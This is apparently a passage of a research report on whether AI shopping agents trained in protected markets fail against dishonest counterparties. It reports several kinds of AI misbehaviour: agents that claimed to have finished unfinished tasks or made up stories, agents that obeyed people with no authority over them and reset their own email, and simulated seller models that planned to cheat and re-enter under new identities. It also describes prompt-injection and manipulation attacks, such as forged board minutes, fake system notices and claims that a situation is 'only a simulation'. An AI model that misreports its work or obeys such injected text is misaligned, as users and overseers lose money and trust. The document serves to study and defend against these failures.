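An agent that leaves a protected market may keep some of its protection. In the United States, a consumer who reports an unauthorised payment is typically liable for at most $50 on a credit card and $500 on a debit card, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025). Credit-card customers can also dispute purchases that never arrive or are not as agreed. PayPal decides disputes by what happened in the transaction, whether a person or an agent made the purchase.

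For many agents, deployment may therefore be more like a soft release than a hard one. That would weaken the third premise, because only part of the cost would return.

It is unclear how large that part is. The liability limits apply to unauthorised payments, and banks tend to treat an agent's purchases as authorised. The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 warns of dispute risk gap in agentic payments* reports a similar concern from a payment-disputes company, which says existing rules assume a human decided to buy. In June 2026, a panellist quoted in Fortune's *AI shopping agents are coming. No one is ready for them* still described liability for agents' actions as unsolved.

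Scammers can also avoid some of these protections, for instance by asking for a bank transfer instead of a card payment. In ScamWorld, agents paid in 22% of the cases where a site directed the money to a private individual. Card disputes also don't help much with a bad bargain that the other side honours. If an agent agrees to pay double the usual price and the consumer receives exactly what it ordered, the consumer may have nothing to dispute.

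Protection that continues after deployment also prolongs the situation in the first premise and the operator's moral hazard. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) explains that when a card customer wins a dispute, the merchant bears the loss in practice. Large merchants may be able to shift some of their risk to the payment platform by contract, which would give the platform a reason to demand more careful agents. Small merchants usually lack the bargaining power to do this.

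### What an analogy can establish

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) distinguishes arguments from analogy that make a conclusion probable from those that only make it worth investigating. It describes how engineers have used water flowing through pipes to make precise predictions of the stresses in a planned structure, because similar equations govern both. It also describes a much weaker analogy from 1785, when the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have life because they, like Earth, orbit the sun and rotate.

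No known equation covers both released parrots and shopping agents, so the animal evidence can at most suggest what to investigate. The philosopher Mary Hesse proposed two conditions to help decide which suggestions are worth pursuing. The features the two cases share should be causally connected to the feature one wants to infer, and the causes that matter in the first case must not be known to be missing from the second. Her causal condition is too strict as a general rule, according to the encyclopedia, but it suits a comparison about causes.

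The conditions give different answers for different mechanisms:

- **Lack of experience:** Training shapes what agents do, as it did for the prairie dogs and salmon, so this part is worth testing even though agents have read about swindlers.
- **Forgetting through disuse:** Fixed weights do not fade, so this part of the analogy fails.
- **Selection:** This part holds only where operators withdraw agents that lose money, or developers choose between versions by their results.

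Many of the ScamWorld agents failed because they treated the user's request as permission to go ahead, even though they had noticed the danger. This kind of failure has no obvious counterpart in animals. Researchers guided by the animal comparison might miss it by looking only for threats an agent has never met.

Failure rates for agents have to come from tests of agents. Animal death rates cannot be used to estimate them, and do not carry over reliably even from one species to another. ScamWorld's failure rate of 11% to 35% was measured only on fraudulent sites, so anyone estimating losses in ordinary use would also have to know how often agents land on such sites.

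## How AI agents have fared in friendly and hostile markets

In 2022, researchers trained simulated prey agents, some with an opponent and some without, and then tested both groups against an opponent. These agents did not trade. Later experiments have put language models into real or simulated markets, but nearly all tested finished agents without varying their training.

### Prey that trained without a predator

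Olmez, Birks and Heppenstall (2022), in *Learning Complex Spatial Behaviours in ABM*, released simulated prey into a walled arena. The prey gained one point for each good object they collected. They lost 0.2 points for each bad object, and one point each time a predator touched them. The predator followed fixed rules, wandering at random until it saw prey and then chasing it. Barriers in the arena blocked its view.

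The prey learned by reinforcement learning. One neural network trained for a million steps with the predator present, and another trained for as long without it. The researchers then ran each of these tests 50 times:

| Predator in training? | Predator in test? | Good objects | Bad objects | Captures | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 1,455 | 491 | 0 | 1,357 |
| No | Yes | 1,477 | 505 | 102 | 1,274 |
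| Yes | Yes | 779 | 707 | 73 | 565 |

The predator caught the sheltered prey about 40% more often than prey that had trained with it, as the animal comparison predicts. Some of the experienced prey hid behind barriers or dodged the predator, while the sheltered prey kept circling towards the nearest good object. Yet the sheltered prey scored more than twice as much, and the predator's arrival lowered their score by only 6%.

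Olmez and colleagues suggest that the exposed prey had learned to avoid the predator at the expense of foraging. That can't be the whole explanation, because the exposed prey also picked up more bad objects, nearly one for every good one, compared with about one for every three good ones among the sheltered prey. Perhaps the predator made it harder to learn which objects were good.

The penalty for being captured was also very small, at one point. Before capture penalties, the sheltered prey scored about 738 points more than the exposed prey, but were caught about 29 more times. They would therefore have stayed ahead unless each capture took away more than about 25 points. This estimate is rough, because a larger penalty during training might have taught the exposed prey to be more careful. But a one-point penalty is more like a small loss in a market with refunds than like a parrot's death.

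Prey that trained longer with the predator were caught more often. They were captured 73 times per test after a million steps of training with it, compared with 55 after 580,000. The extra training more than doubled the number of good objects they collected, and they took more risks to get them.

All 50 tests used the same trained networks, so one lucky or unlucky training run could explain much of the difference, just as one unusual paddock could have in the bilby experiment. The researchers also did not test the exposed prey without the predator, which would have shown whether they were simply poor foragers.

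### A friendly market among colleagues

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which AI agents traded real goods for 69 of the company's employees. In December 2025, Anthropic's model Claude interviewed each volunteer about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. Claude agents then advertised and haggled on the company's chat system for a week. Each had $100 to spend and could make deals without anyone's approval. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, including one that got an employee a snowboard identical to one he already owned. The employees then met to exchange the goods.

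The researchers secretly ran four versions of the market at once, but only one counted. In two versions, the large model Claude Opus 4.5 represented everyone. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead. Many items sold in more than one version, so the researchers could compare what the two models got for the same item.

On average, Opus sellers got $2.68 more for an item, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less. These differences were about 13% and 12% of the average price, which was about $20. One seller's broken bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Opus users also completed about two more deals each.

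The employees did not notice the difference. They rated deals by Opus 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku 4.06, on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of 28 people who had Opus in one mixed version and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance.

A friendly market can hide such a deficit because every deal looks normal. Haiku's users saw finished sales at plausible prices. They couldn't tell that they had lost money because only the researchers could see what Opus got for the same bicycle.

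Users would be slow to notice the loss from experience. If the fair price of a second-hand item is uncertain by about $10 (one standard deviation), a user who overpaid by an average of $2.45 would need about 67 purchases, and a fair-price estimate for each, to distinguish the loss from chance (2 × $10 ÷ √67 ≈ $2.44).

Friendly counterparties also keep the loss small because they don't seek out weaker agents. Opus agents sold to Haiku agents for $24.18 on average, and to other Opus agents for $18.63. Some of this gap probably comes from differences in the items sold, since it is twice the estimate for identical items. But a seller who could recognise Haiku buyers would have good reason to seek them out.

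Anthropic says that it did not make the market especially competitive or adversarial, so the experiment tested how well agents bargain but not how well they resist fraud. A completely gullible agent could have done as well as a sceptical one. The agents did sometimes make things up. One claimed to have been busy moving house while arranging for a colleague to spend a day with a dog, which was harmless among colleagues.

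### The office shop and the newsroom

In Project Vend, a Claude agent ran a small shop whose customers tried to exploit it. Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, started the shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office with a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. The agent later also ran shops in New York and London, and in late 2025 Anthropic lent it to the Wall Street Journal's newsroom.

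| Setting | Model | Financial result |
|---|---|---|
| First office shop | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Lost money |
| Later office shops | Claude Sonnet 4.0, then 4.5 | Few loss-making weeks by the end |
| Newsroom, first week | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | More than $1,000 in the red |
| Newsroom, remaining two weeks | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gave its stock away again |

The later office shops had better tools and procedures, as well as a second agent, called Seymour Cash, that acted as chief executive. It cut discounts by about 80% and halved the number of free items, but it tripled refunds and doubled store credits. It approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic suspects the shop became profitable in spite of its chief executive.

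Some of the improvement may also have come from easier customers. Anthropic's staff had manipulated the agent from the beginning, but by the second phase they were getting tired of pressing it for deals, and Anthropic had added no new defences against manipulation. Staff who still tried could fool the agent. One claimed, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for a particular name for the chief executive. The agent believed this, confused naming the chief executive with choosing one, and announced that an employee had won the job.

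The newsroom trial went much worse. Joanna Stern, the journalist who stocked the machine, described it in an article that also appeared in the Greek newspaper To Vima. The Sonnet 3.7 version followed its rules strictly when only a handful of people could talk to it, but then nearly 70 journalists joined the chat. After more than 140 messages, one of them persuaded the agent that it was a Soviet vending machine, and it announced a free-for-all. Another made up a company rule against charging, and the agent cut every price to zero. It also bought a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, and gave both away.

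The Sonnet 4.5 version came with a second agent as its chief executive and at first refused to lower prices. A journalist then produced a forged document and fake board minutes suspending the chief executive's powers and all profit-making. Both agents accepted the suspension, and everything became free again. They ran on the same model, so the second agent was a poor check on the first.

The newsroom trial was not really a release from shelter, because the Sonnet 3.7 version had already lost money to manipulative customers in the office. The newsroom only had more of them. Anthropic had not trained any of the models to be shopkeepers, so years of honest customers could not have weakened them. The company had planned the trial as a stress test after its own staff lost interest. The journalists knew they were meant to find flaws, and Anthropic said the agent had fewer guardrails than the Claude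 models it offers the public.

The Sonnet 4.5 version is more like a released animal, because it had done well among customers who had mostly stopped attacking it. Its failure in the newsroom suggests that an agent's profits from good-faith customers are a poor guide to how it will handle hostile ones. But nobody counted the attacks in either place, and the trial doesn't show that the easier customers caused the weakness.

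Anthropic and Andon Labs offered a different explanation for the second collapse. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and the long conversations may have filled that space until the agent lost track of its goals. If so, the agent had a defence that worked until the volume of messages grew too large, which would rarely happen in an honest market.

The project continued after the trial, and by June 2026 it had grown into AI-run stores and cafés, according to *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

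### Honest and dishonest restaurants

In a simulated market, researchers can test the same agent with honest and dishonest sellers while keeping other conditions equal. Bansal, Hua and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, built such a market in *Magentic Marketplace* (2025). Customers' agents searched for Mexican restaurants or building contractors, asked questions, received offers and paid, while businesses' agents responded. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

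To study manipulation, the researchers changed how a business described itself:

| Condition | What the description contained |
|---|---|
| Control | An honest advertisement |
| Authority | Invented awards and certificates |
| Social proof | Invented reviews and customer numbers |
| Loss aversion | Warnings about food poisoning at rivals |
| Basic prompt injection | Text posing as a system instruction to choose this business |
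| Strong prompt injection | A fake emergency notice that rivals were closed or under investigation |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to all of these. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also resisted most of them, although strong prompt injection had some effect on Gemini in the restaurant market. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, did much worse. Prompt injection often made them send all their payments to the dishonest business, and fake awards or reviews also brought it extra payments.

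This is a problem for a simple version of the shelter argument, because developers had presumably trained all of these models mostly on ordinary tasks, yet only some resisted the tricks. General ability may explain part of the difference, or some developers may have trained their models against such attacks. The experiment varied the sellers but not the training, so it cannot show why the models differed.

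Sonnet 4.5 also had a weakness unrelated to lies, which all the other models shared. It tended to accept whichever offer arrived first. Depending on the model and market, the models chose the first of three offers 60% to 100% of the time and rarely chose the third. GPT-4.1 had the lowest rate. In the contractor market, it took the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13%. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o took the first offer 100% of the time in some conditions.

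The researchers' measure of a customer's gain shows how this could be expensive:

gain = V × F − P

V is the value of the order to the customer, which the researchers set at twice its average price. F is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it does not, and P is the price. Suppose an order costs $10 on average, so V is $20. A customer who accepts the first offer at $12 gains $8, but would have gained $11 from a later offer at $9. If the first restaurant also lacks the parking the customer asked for, F is 0 and the customer loses the whole $12.

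Taking the first offer costs the customer nothing if all three offers are equally good. But an agent that does not wait cannot know whether the next offer is better, so a dishonest seller can exploit it without fake awards, simply by replying quickly with a high price.

More search results also reduced customers' gains. When Bansal and colleagues raised the number of results from three to 100, the total gain fell by 65% for customers using Claude Sonnet 4, by 44% for those using GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and by only 4% for those using GPT-4o. They suspect that agents contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted their early offers.

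An agent that moves from a small vetted platform to a large open market could do worse even if every seller there were honest, much as translocation often harms wild-caught animals as well as captive-bred ones.

### Rules that make sellers honest

Researchers wrote the false claims that restaurants made in Magentic Marketplace, but the sellers in TruthMarketTwin, the simulated market from *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, chose for themselves whether to lie. GPT-4o played both the buyers and the sellers. Each seller decided what quality of product to make and what quality to advertise, while the platform fixed the prices. Buyers learned the true quality only after paying, and then rated the seller.

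When ratings were the only check on dishonesty, sellers earned the most per sale by lying. A seller earned $4 from a high-quality product described honestly, $1 from a low-quality product described honestly, and $6 from a low-quality product sold as high-quality, which left the buyer $4 worse off.

In the other version of the market, sellers could attach a warrant, which meant putting up $8 as a guarantee for a high-quality claim. A buyer who had received something worse could pay $1 to challenge the claim and collect the $8. If buyers challenge a share p of false claims, a seller who makes one earns on average:

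$6 − $8 × p

This falls below the $4 from honesty once p exceeds 25%, so buyers can make lying unprofitable without challenging every false claim.

The researchers ran each version five times. These are the averages:

| | Ratings only | Ratings and warrants |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit sales | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| All sales | 357 | 462 |
| Total seller profit | 1,234 | 1,625 |
| Total buyer gain | 776 | 1,485 |

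Counterfeits fell from about 13% of sales to 3%, though the share varied a lot between runs. Honest trade also became more profitable for both sides.

Before the sellers acted, the researchers also asked them about their plans. In the market with ratings only, every seller planned to take advantage of the last rounds, when a bad rating could no longer hurt it. In 63% of cases, sellers planned to escape a bad reputation by returning under a new identity. The questions themselves may have suggested these strategies to the models, but nobody had told the sellers to cheat.

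Warrants worked less well in a price war than under higher fees or heavy debts. The researchers let sellers exchange messages and introduced one of these three pressures. With warrants, counterfeit sales averaged zero under higher fees and one under heavy debts, but eight in the price war, close to the ten with ratings only. A price war reduces the profit from honest sales, which may give sellers more reason to cheat.

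Oddly, under all three kinds of pressure there were far fewer counterfeits in the ratings-only market than the original 45.8. The runs with pressure also let sellers message one another, which the original runs did not, so the messages may have mattered more than the pressure.

In these results, the same model traded fairly under one set of rules and cheated more under another, so whether a counterparty is hostile may depend partly on the market's rules. A protected market could therefore become hostile without any new traders if the platform weakened its guarantees or announced that it would close.

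With a warrant, a careless buyer that falls for a false claim loses $4, then pays a $1 fee to collect $8, and ends up $3 ahead. A buyer that believed every warranted claim and challenged every false one would have no financial reason to become more suspicious. Refunds had the same effect in the cost model.

### Agents that deal with strangers

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues studied agents under both friendly and hostile conditions, though not in a market. In February 2026 they gave six agents email accounts, a chat server and control of their own virtual computers. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. The agents first sent greetings to members of the laboratory. Twenty AI researchers then spent two weeks working with them and trying to break them.

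Agents were clumsy in the friendly tasks. One agent, told by its owner to check its email and reply where appropriate, kept answering the same messages because nobody had told it when to stop. The problems were more serious in the hostile tests, where agents obeyed people who had no authority over them, revealed sensitive information and fell for impersonation. Some reported finishing tasks they had not finished.

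In one case, a researcher who was not the agent's owner gave it a made-up password to keep secret, then pressed the agent to delete the email containing the password. The agent had no tool for deleting single messages, so it proposed resetting its whole email setup. It asked the researcher to confirm, when it should have asked its owner. It then went ahead with the reset, which cut off its own access to its mail.

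A shopping agent could try to check whether a seller is genuine by asking the seller. Like the parrots that scattered when they needed to flock, it would respond to danger in a way that does not protect it.

Shapira and colleagues set out to find which failures were possible, not how common they were, so their eleven case studies give no failure rates to compare between friendly and hostile users. They also went against the security advice for OpenClaw, the software that ran the agents, by letting untrusted people into the agents' chat channels.

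### Tests from late 2026

Newer models still make many mistakes when nobody is trying to cheat them. In *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops*, Roberts (2026) reports that Visa tested 22 agents by sending them to buy a television, a laptop and a hair appliance. Another AI agent played the shopper and volunteered only some of its needs. To succeed, the purchasing agent had to ask for the rest and buy a product that met them all.

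The agents succeeded about 57% of the time. The best two, which ran on models from Google and Meta, succeeded 82% of the time. The best Claude agent reached 76% and an OpenAI agent 64%. Roberts reports 15 shopping trips per agent, but these percentages fit 45 trips better, perhaps 15 for each product. Even with 45 trips, chance could easily explain the gap between 82% and 76%.

Avoiding fraud and buying the right product seem to be largely separate skills. In the Christmas shopping test that Manic reported, Claude Opus never bought the fake deal, but the Claude agent in Visa's test failed on about a quarter of the shopping trips that involved no fraud. The two tests may have used different Claude models. Anyone who measures only completed purchases could easily confuse being cheated with buying the wrong product.

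Another recent test helps to estimate how often agents meet dishonest shops. *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes how the company Podqi asked three chatbots where to buy about 151 brands. Risky sites, such as imitations of real retailers, appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of the answers that included a risky site, 57% recommended it, 34% listed it without comment and 9% warned against it. Small brands and questions about regional websites caused the most trouble.

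The ScamWorld agents took a harmful final step on 11% to 35% of scam sites. If an agent visited a risky site on 4% to 15% of its shopping trips and failed at the same rates there, it would fall for a scam on between 0.4% and 5% of trips. The true rate could easily lie outside this range, because the figures come from different models and different kinds of dishonest site, and because an agent would not visit every shop that a chatbot lists. Still, an agent's record on ordinary trips can look good for a long time. At a rate of 0.4%, about half of all users would make 170 trips without their agent falling for a scam.

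### What a proper test would need

Several experiments have tested the same agent in both friendly and hostile settings. The customer agents in Magentic Marketplace met honest and dishonest businesses, the ScamWorld agents visited real and fraudulent sites, and the coffee traders bargained with and without strange tactics. TruthMarketTwin used the same model under two sets of rules. These comparisons show how much a hostile setting harms a given agent, but not whether training in a sheltered setting made the harm worse. Of the studies in this section, only the predator simulation varied the training, and it tested only one network from each kind of training.

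A proper test would start with identical copies of one model. Developers would train some copies only on honest trades, and others on a mixture of honest and hostile ones, with the same total amount of training. They would then test every copy with both kinds of counterparty. Suppose the agents earned these amounts per trade:

| Training | Honest counterparties | Hostile counterparties |
|---|---|---|
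| Honest trades only | $1.00 | −$0.50 |
| Honest and hostile trades | $0.90 | $0.40 |

Hostile counterparties cost the sheltered agents $1.50 per trade and the exposed agents $0.50. Shelter therefore accounts for $1.00 of the sheltered agents' loss, and even experienced agents lose the other $0.50.

In these invented figures, the exposed agents earn $0.10 less than the sheltered ones per honest trade, perhaps because they reject some good offers, and $0.90 more per hostile trade. They therefore earn more overall only if more than one trade in ten is hostile. A test without honest counterparties would miss the loss on honest trades and would make an agent that refused every deal look excellent.

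The developers would have to repeat the training several times for each group, because copies can turn out differently by chance. The hostile counterparties in the final test should also use some tricks that neither group saw in training. Otherwise the exposed agents might do better only because they had memorised the tricks.

Agents sheltered by vetting and agents sheltered by refunds should form separate groups, since only the refund group would meet any fraud during training.

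If failures are rare, such a test would need many trades. Distinguishing a failure rate of 0.5% from one of 1% with reasonable confidence would take about 4,700 hostile trades per group, and more if copies from different training runs vary a lot. That many trades would be impractical in an office shop, but simulated markets already run thousands.

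## Preparing AI agents for hostile counterparties

A developer who finds that an agent loses money to dishonest traders can use the failures to train it. This kind of hardening usually has four steps:

1. Generate attacks, such as false claims about a product or instructions hidden in a web page.
2. Run the agent against them and record what it does and what it loses.
3. Train the agent on the results, rewarding it both for avoiding losses and for completing honest trades.
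4. Test it on attacks held back from the training.

The developer then looks for attacks that still work and starts again.

The attacks held back for testing should differ in kind from the ones used in training. An agent trained on 900 fake awards will probably do well on another 100, but the developer learns little from this about how the agent would respond to a forged contract.

Finding enough varied attacks is difficult. In Latent Space's *Red-Teaming after Mythos*, a June 2026 interview, Zico Kolter says that leading models often refuse to attack other models, so his company, Gray Swan, trains special ones to do it. He adds that bigger models don't resist attacks better unless developers train them to. Gray Swan sells such services, so Kolter has an interest in this view, but an academic study of simulated markets also found size to be a poor guide to resistance.

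### Training agents in two failing markets

That study, *Agent Bazaar*, comes from Princeton and tests agents in two markets that fail for different reasons. In one, five firms sell the same product for a simulated year, and each customer compares a few prices and buys from the cheapest. The firms can undercut one another until they sell below cost and go bankrupt. Because no one cheats, training an agent to spot fraud would not protect it from this. When customers compared three prices, 87% of the firms run by Gemini 3 Flash went bankrupt, compared with 67% for GPT 5.4 and none for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

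In the other market, 12 sellers offer used cars to 12 buyers. One dishonest operator controls several of the sellers, advertises poor cars as good ones, and replaces any seller whose ratings fall too low. The researchers first told the buyers to be sceptical. They listed typical prices for each level of quality, warned that some sellers lie, and asked the buyers to consider the seller's reputation and their own past purchases. When half the sellers were dishonest, these instructions cut the dishonest sellers' share of revenue by about 30%. The buyers made about as many purchases as before, and went from heavy losses to nearly breaking even.

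The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, on records of both markets. In the car market, they raised the number of dishonest sellers among the 12 from three to about seven as the buyer improved. The share of dishonest sellers the buyer missed fell by a third, from 12% to 8%.

Training had a larger effect in the pricing market, where the survival rate of firms rose from 21% to 87%. The trained firms kept their prices above cost, which also helped untrained competitors, whose survival rate rose from 0% to 68%.

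The car buyer's skill carried over to markets with more dishonest sellers, but the sellers kept using the same kind of fraud. The trained agents always faced fixed copies of one model, and by the paper's own account, nobody has tested the agents against traders who keep adapting. The fourth step of hardening is therefore largely missing. Instructions alone worked poorly in harder conditions. When customers compared five prices, more than 65% of firms went bankrupt even though all five had been told not to sell below cost.

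The trained model ranked first of 20 models on the paper's overall score, ahead of one 45 times its size. But it was the only one that had practised in the kind of market used for scoring.

### Tactics that people might not think of

The coffee experiment is mainly a study of how to generate attacks. Each buyer had $30 and five turns to get some of the seller's ten beans. When Huang and colleagues asked a model for bargaining tricks, it produced familiar ones, such as opening with an extreme price. They then gave it 2,500 Wikipedia articles, many unrelated to bargaining, and asked for about 12 tactics based on each, which produced some 30,000 tactics. An article about neural networks, for example, led to a buyer that claimed its payment software mathematically could not go above $3.

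Huang and colleagues suggest that training prepares models for tricks that work on people, but not for other tricks. Models first learn from human-written text, which describes human weaknesses. People then judge which behaviour looks threatening, and human testers try the attacks they can imagine. A trick that no person would fall for may not come up at any of these stages.

The results fit this hypothesis, but they also fit other explanations. GPT-5 lost money in 0.5% of rounds with the tactics and in none of its 1,000 ordinary rounds. If its loss rate had been 0.5% in the ordinary rounds too, the chance of seeing no losses would have been about 0.7%, so the tactics clearly had some effect. But the ordinary rounds contained no tactics, so this comparison can't show that strangeness matters. That would require running thousands of familiar tactics in the same way and comparing the loss rates.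 The line between strange and familiar is also blurry. An invented treaty is an odd story, but it is also an appeal to authority, one of the familiar tricks that the models resisted. The small Qwen model, which lost money in 17.1% of rounds, may bargain badly in general.

The study did not try the tactics on people either. Gray Swan ran a contest that comes closer, in which attackers could try to deceive either human workers or AI agents doing the same tasks in a web browser. Its chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, said in the Latent Space interview that skilled attackers fooled the people 60% to 70% of the time but almost never fooled a couple of the models. Yet he says some leading models will forward a user's email to a stranger if they receive a message saying the situation is only a simulation. People and models seem to have different weaknesses, but the attackers chose different tricks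 for each, so the contest does not show how often the same trick works on both. A more direct test of the hypothesis would be to train one copy of a model on familiar tactics and another on strange ones, then try new strange tactics on both.

A line of ordinary software that blocked every sale below $4 would have prevented all the coffee seller's losses, even if the seller had recognised none of these tricks. This works only when the agent's owner can state a limit in advance, which is harder for someone buying an unfamiliar product from an unfamiliar shop.

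### Resistance to prompt injection in late 2026

Developers publish much more about prompt injection than about dishonest bargaining, so it gives a better picture of how well current agents resist attack. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, from September, reports these results:

| Test | Tries per scenario | How the attacker prepared | Success without extra safeguards | Success with them |
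|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known attacks, 37 scenarios | 15 | Fixed list | 1.0% within 15 tries | Not tested |
| Coding, 40 scenarios | 200 | Trained on the same scenarios | 9.26% of tries | 2.05% |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | Trained longer, on more varied attacks | 56.87% of tries | 12.80% |
| Controlling a computer, 14 scenarios | 200 | Trained on the same scenarios | 0.07% of tries | 0.07% |
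| Web browsing, 110 scenarios | 10 | Attacks developed against an older model | 2.64% of tries | 0% |

Gray Swan ran the test with known attacks from its public competitions, chosen because they worked on several models. The attacks succeeded within 15 tries 9.2% of the time against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most others.

For the coding tests, Gray Swan trained an attacking model against earlier versions of Claude and then used it unchanged on the new ones. The attacker had adapted to the scenarios but not to Fable 5.1, so an attacker who could also practise against Fable 5.1 might do better.

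Claude Opus 5 gave way to 2.7% of the first coding attacker's tries and 91% of the stronger one's in the same scenarios. Anthropic regards the stronger attacker as a stress test, because real attackers seldom know the exact task or get 200 tries at it. That is reasonable for an attack on one user's agent, but a scammer with a fake shop knows what agents come there to do and gets another try with each new one.

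If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

In the test with known attacks, the attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1 in five of 7,124 runs, or 0.07%. At that rate, the formula gives about a 1.0% chance of at least one success in 15 tries, which matches the published figure, and 13% in 200 tries.

But tries are not always independent. VentureBeat reports that when an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, was controlling a computer, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first try and 78.6% within 200 tries. Under the formula, success would be almost certain within 30 tries, so some scenarios must have been much harder to attack than others.

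Most of the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 got past an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's system passes requests to that model when a filter suspects they involve hacking. In the test with the stronger coding attacker, this happened to about 64% of requests, and every successful attack came through the older model. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself without a failure. The precaution against hacking had therefore made the system more vulnerable to these attacks. The two models did not face quite the same test, though, since the filter decided which requests each received, and the attacker had trained on earlier Claude models.

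Newer models have since appeared. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, also from September, reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection test, but is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced another Fable upgrade in November, so the figures for Fable 5.1 no longer describe Anthropic's latest model.

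### How hardening compares with training animals

Animal trainers often measured only whether an animal hid or fled, and the polecats that learned to hide sooner survived no better. Tests of AI agents usually come closer to measuring harm. The coffee experiment counted sales made at a loss, and in Anthropic's browser test a program checked whether the agent had carried out the hidden instruction. The detection rate in *Agent Bazaar* is a less direct measure, as hiding was for the animals, because a buyer could recognise every dishonest seller and still overpay an honest one.

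But all of these losses happened in tests. None of these studies released hardened and unhardened versions of an agent into ordinary use and compared how much money their users lost, which would be the equivalent of counting surviving animals.

Training against one threat may not protect against another. Dingoes killed quolls that had learned to avoid toads. Gray Swan keeps adding to its list of known attacks, so comparing an agent's results on different versions gives some idea of how far its defences extend. When Opus 5 came out, attackers succeeded against it within 15 tries 2.0% of the time, according to The Decoder. By September, Anthropic was using a version of the list with 670 more attacks and nine more scenarios, and the success rate against Opus 5 was 4.8%. The rate for Fable 5 rose from 2.8% to 6.5%.

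New attacks probably explain most of this increase. Anthropic had also started to include the switch to older models in this test, but attacks on Fable 5 succeeded slightly less often when an older model answered, so the switch is unlikely to be the cause. The defences therefore mostly carried over to the new attacks, but they can also fail almost entirely, as they did against the stronger coding attacker.

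### Simulation and real exposure

The bilbies that had lived with cats had faced real predators, but most hardening of AI agents takes place in simulations, and a model may detect the difference. Fredrikson says that when a test looks artificial, models often reason that nothing is at stake and do something harmful. Such a test would make an agent look more dangerous than it is. Attackers can also exploit this by telling an agent that a real situation is a simulation.

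Other models might be more careful when they suspect a test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses the company's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, in which awareness of being tested appeared to influence the model's choices in 43% of transcripts. The figure for Opus 5 was 32%. cheema complains that Anthropic does not report whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, nobody can say how to adjust a good result from a simulated market to predict behavior in a real one.

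Real people can also expose an agent to tricks that its developer did not think to simulate, as the journalists did with the shopkeeper in Project Vend. A bug bounty, which pays outsiders for attacks that work, is a more controlled way to find such tricks. Anthropic has included a live bounty in its prompt-injection tests.

It is still unclear how much real exposure adds to a good simulation. To find out, a developer could give two groups of agents the same amount of training, one entirely in simulation and the other partly through small trades with real strangers, and test both on new attacks.

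### Refusing good trades

An agent that never buys anything will never be cheated, so a developer who rewards only the avoidance of fraud may get a useless agent. *Agent Bazaar* guards against this by giving fraud detection 40% of the weight in the car buyer's reward and splitting the rest equally between the buyer's gains and the health of the market.

During training, the buyer's rate of buying from honest sellers varied between 17% and 33%, which the researchers take to mean that it was cautious but still willing to trade. The figure is hard to judge because a buyer could see up to five cars in a round but buy only one. Even a perfect buyer would pass up many honest offers. It would be better to compare the buyer's choices with those of a buyer who knew every car's true quality.

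A fall in the number of trades can be just as ambiguous. Untrained buyers made about ten offers per round when three of the 12 sellers were dishonest, and six when nine were dishonest. The buyers may have become more timid, or they may have made fewer offers because there were only three honest sellers instead of nine.

How suspicious an agent should be depends on what it stands to gain and lose. Suppose an honest trade gains the user G, a dishonest one loses L, and the agent thinks the seller is dishonest with probability q. Buying is worthwhile on average if:

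q < G ÷ (G + L)

If the user would gain $3 from an honest trade and lose $50 to a dishonest seller, the agent should buy only if q, the chance that the seller is dishonest, is below about 6%. If the platform refunds 90% of the loss, the remaining loss L is $5 and the limit rises to 37.5%. An agent that has learned to accept a 20% risk in the protected market is choosing sensibly there but would be reckless outside it. An agent trained for the open web would refuse many worthwhile trades on a platform with refunds. A developer could avoid both mistakes by training the agent under several refund policies and telling it each time which one applies.

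A model may similarly refuse harmless user requests in order to avoid helping with harmful ones. Anthropic found that, of the models it tested, Opus 5.5 helped with legitimate security tasks most often but refused malicious requests least often. Helping with harmless requests and refusing harmful ones do not always conflict, however. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handled unsafe requests better than its predecessor while refusing fewer harmless ones.

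### Staged deployment

A developer can limit the damage from undiscovered weaknesses by releasing an agent in stages, starting with small budgets and few copies. If the agent does well, the developer raises the spending limit and lets it deal with less thoroughly vetted sellers. Moseby and colleagues proposed a similar approach for prey, exposing them to one predator at first and adding more if the population coped.

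A useful rule of thumb is that if nothing goes wrong in n independent trades, the failure rate is probably below 3 ÷ n, with 95% confidence. An invented plan might look like this:

| Stage | Most the agent can lose per trade | Trades | Failure rate probably below, if none fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5 | 600 | 0.5% |
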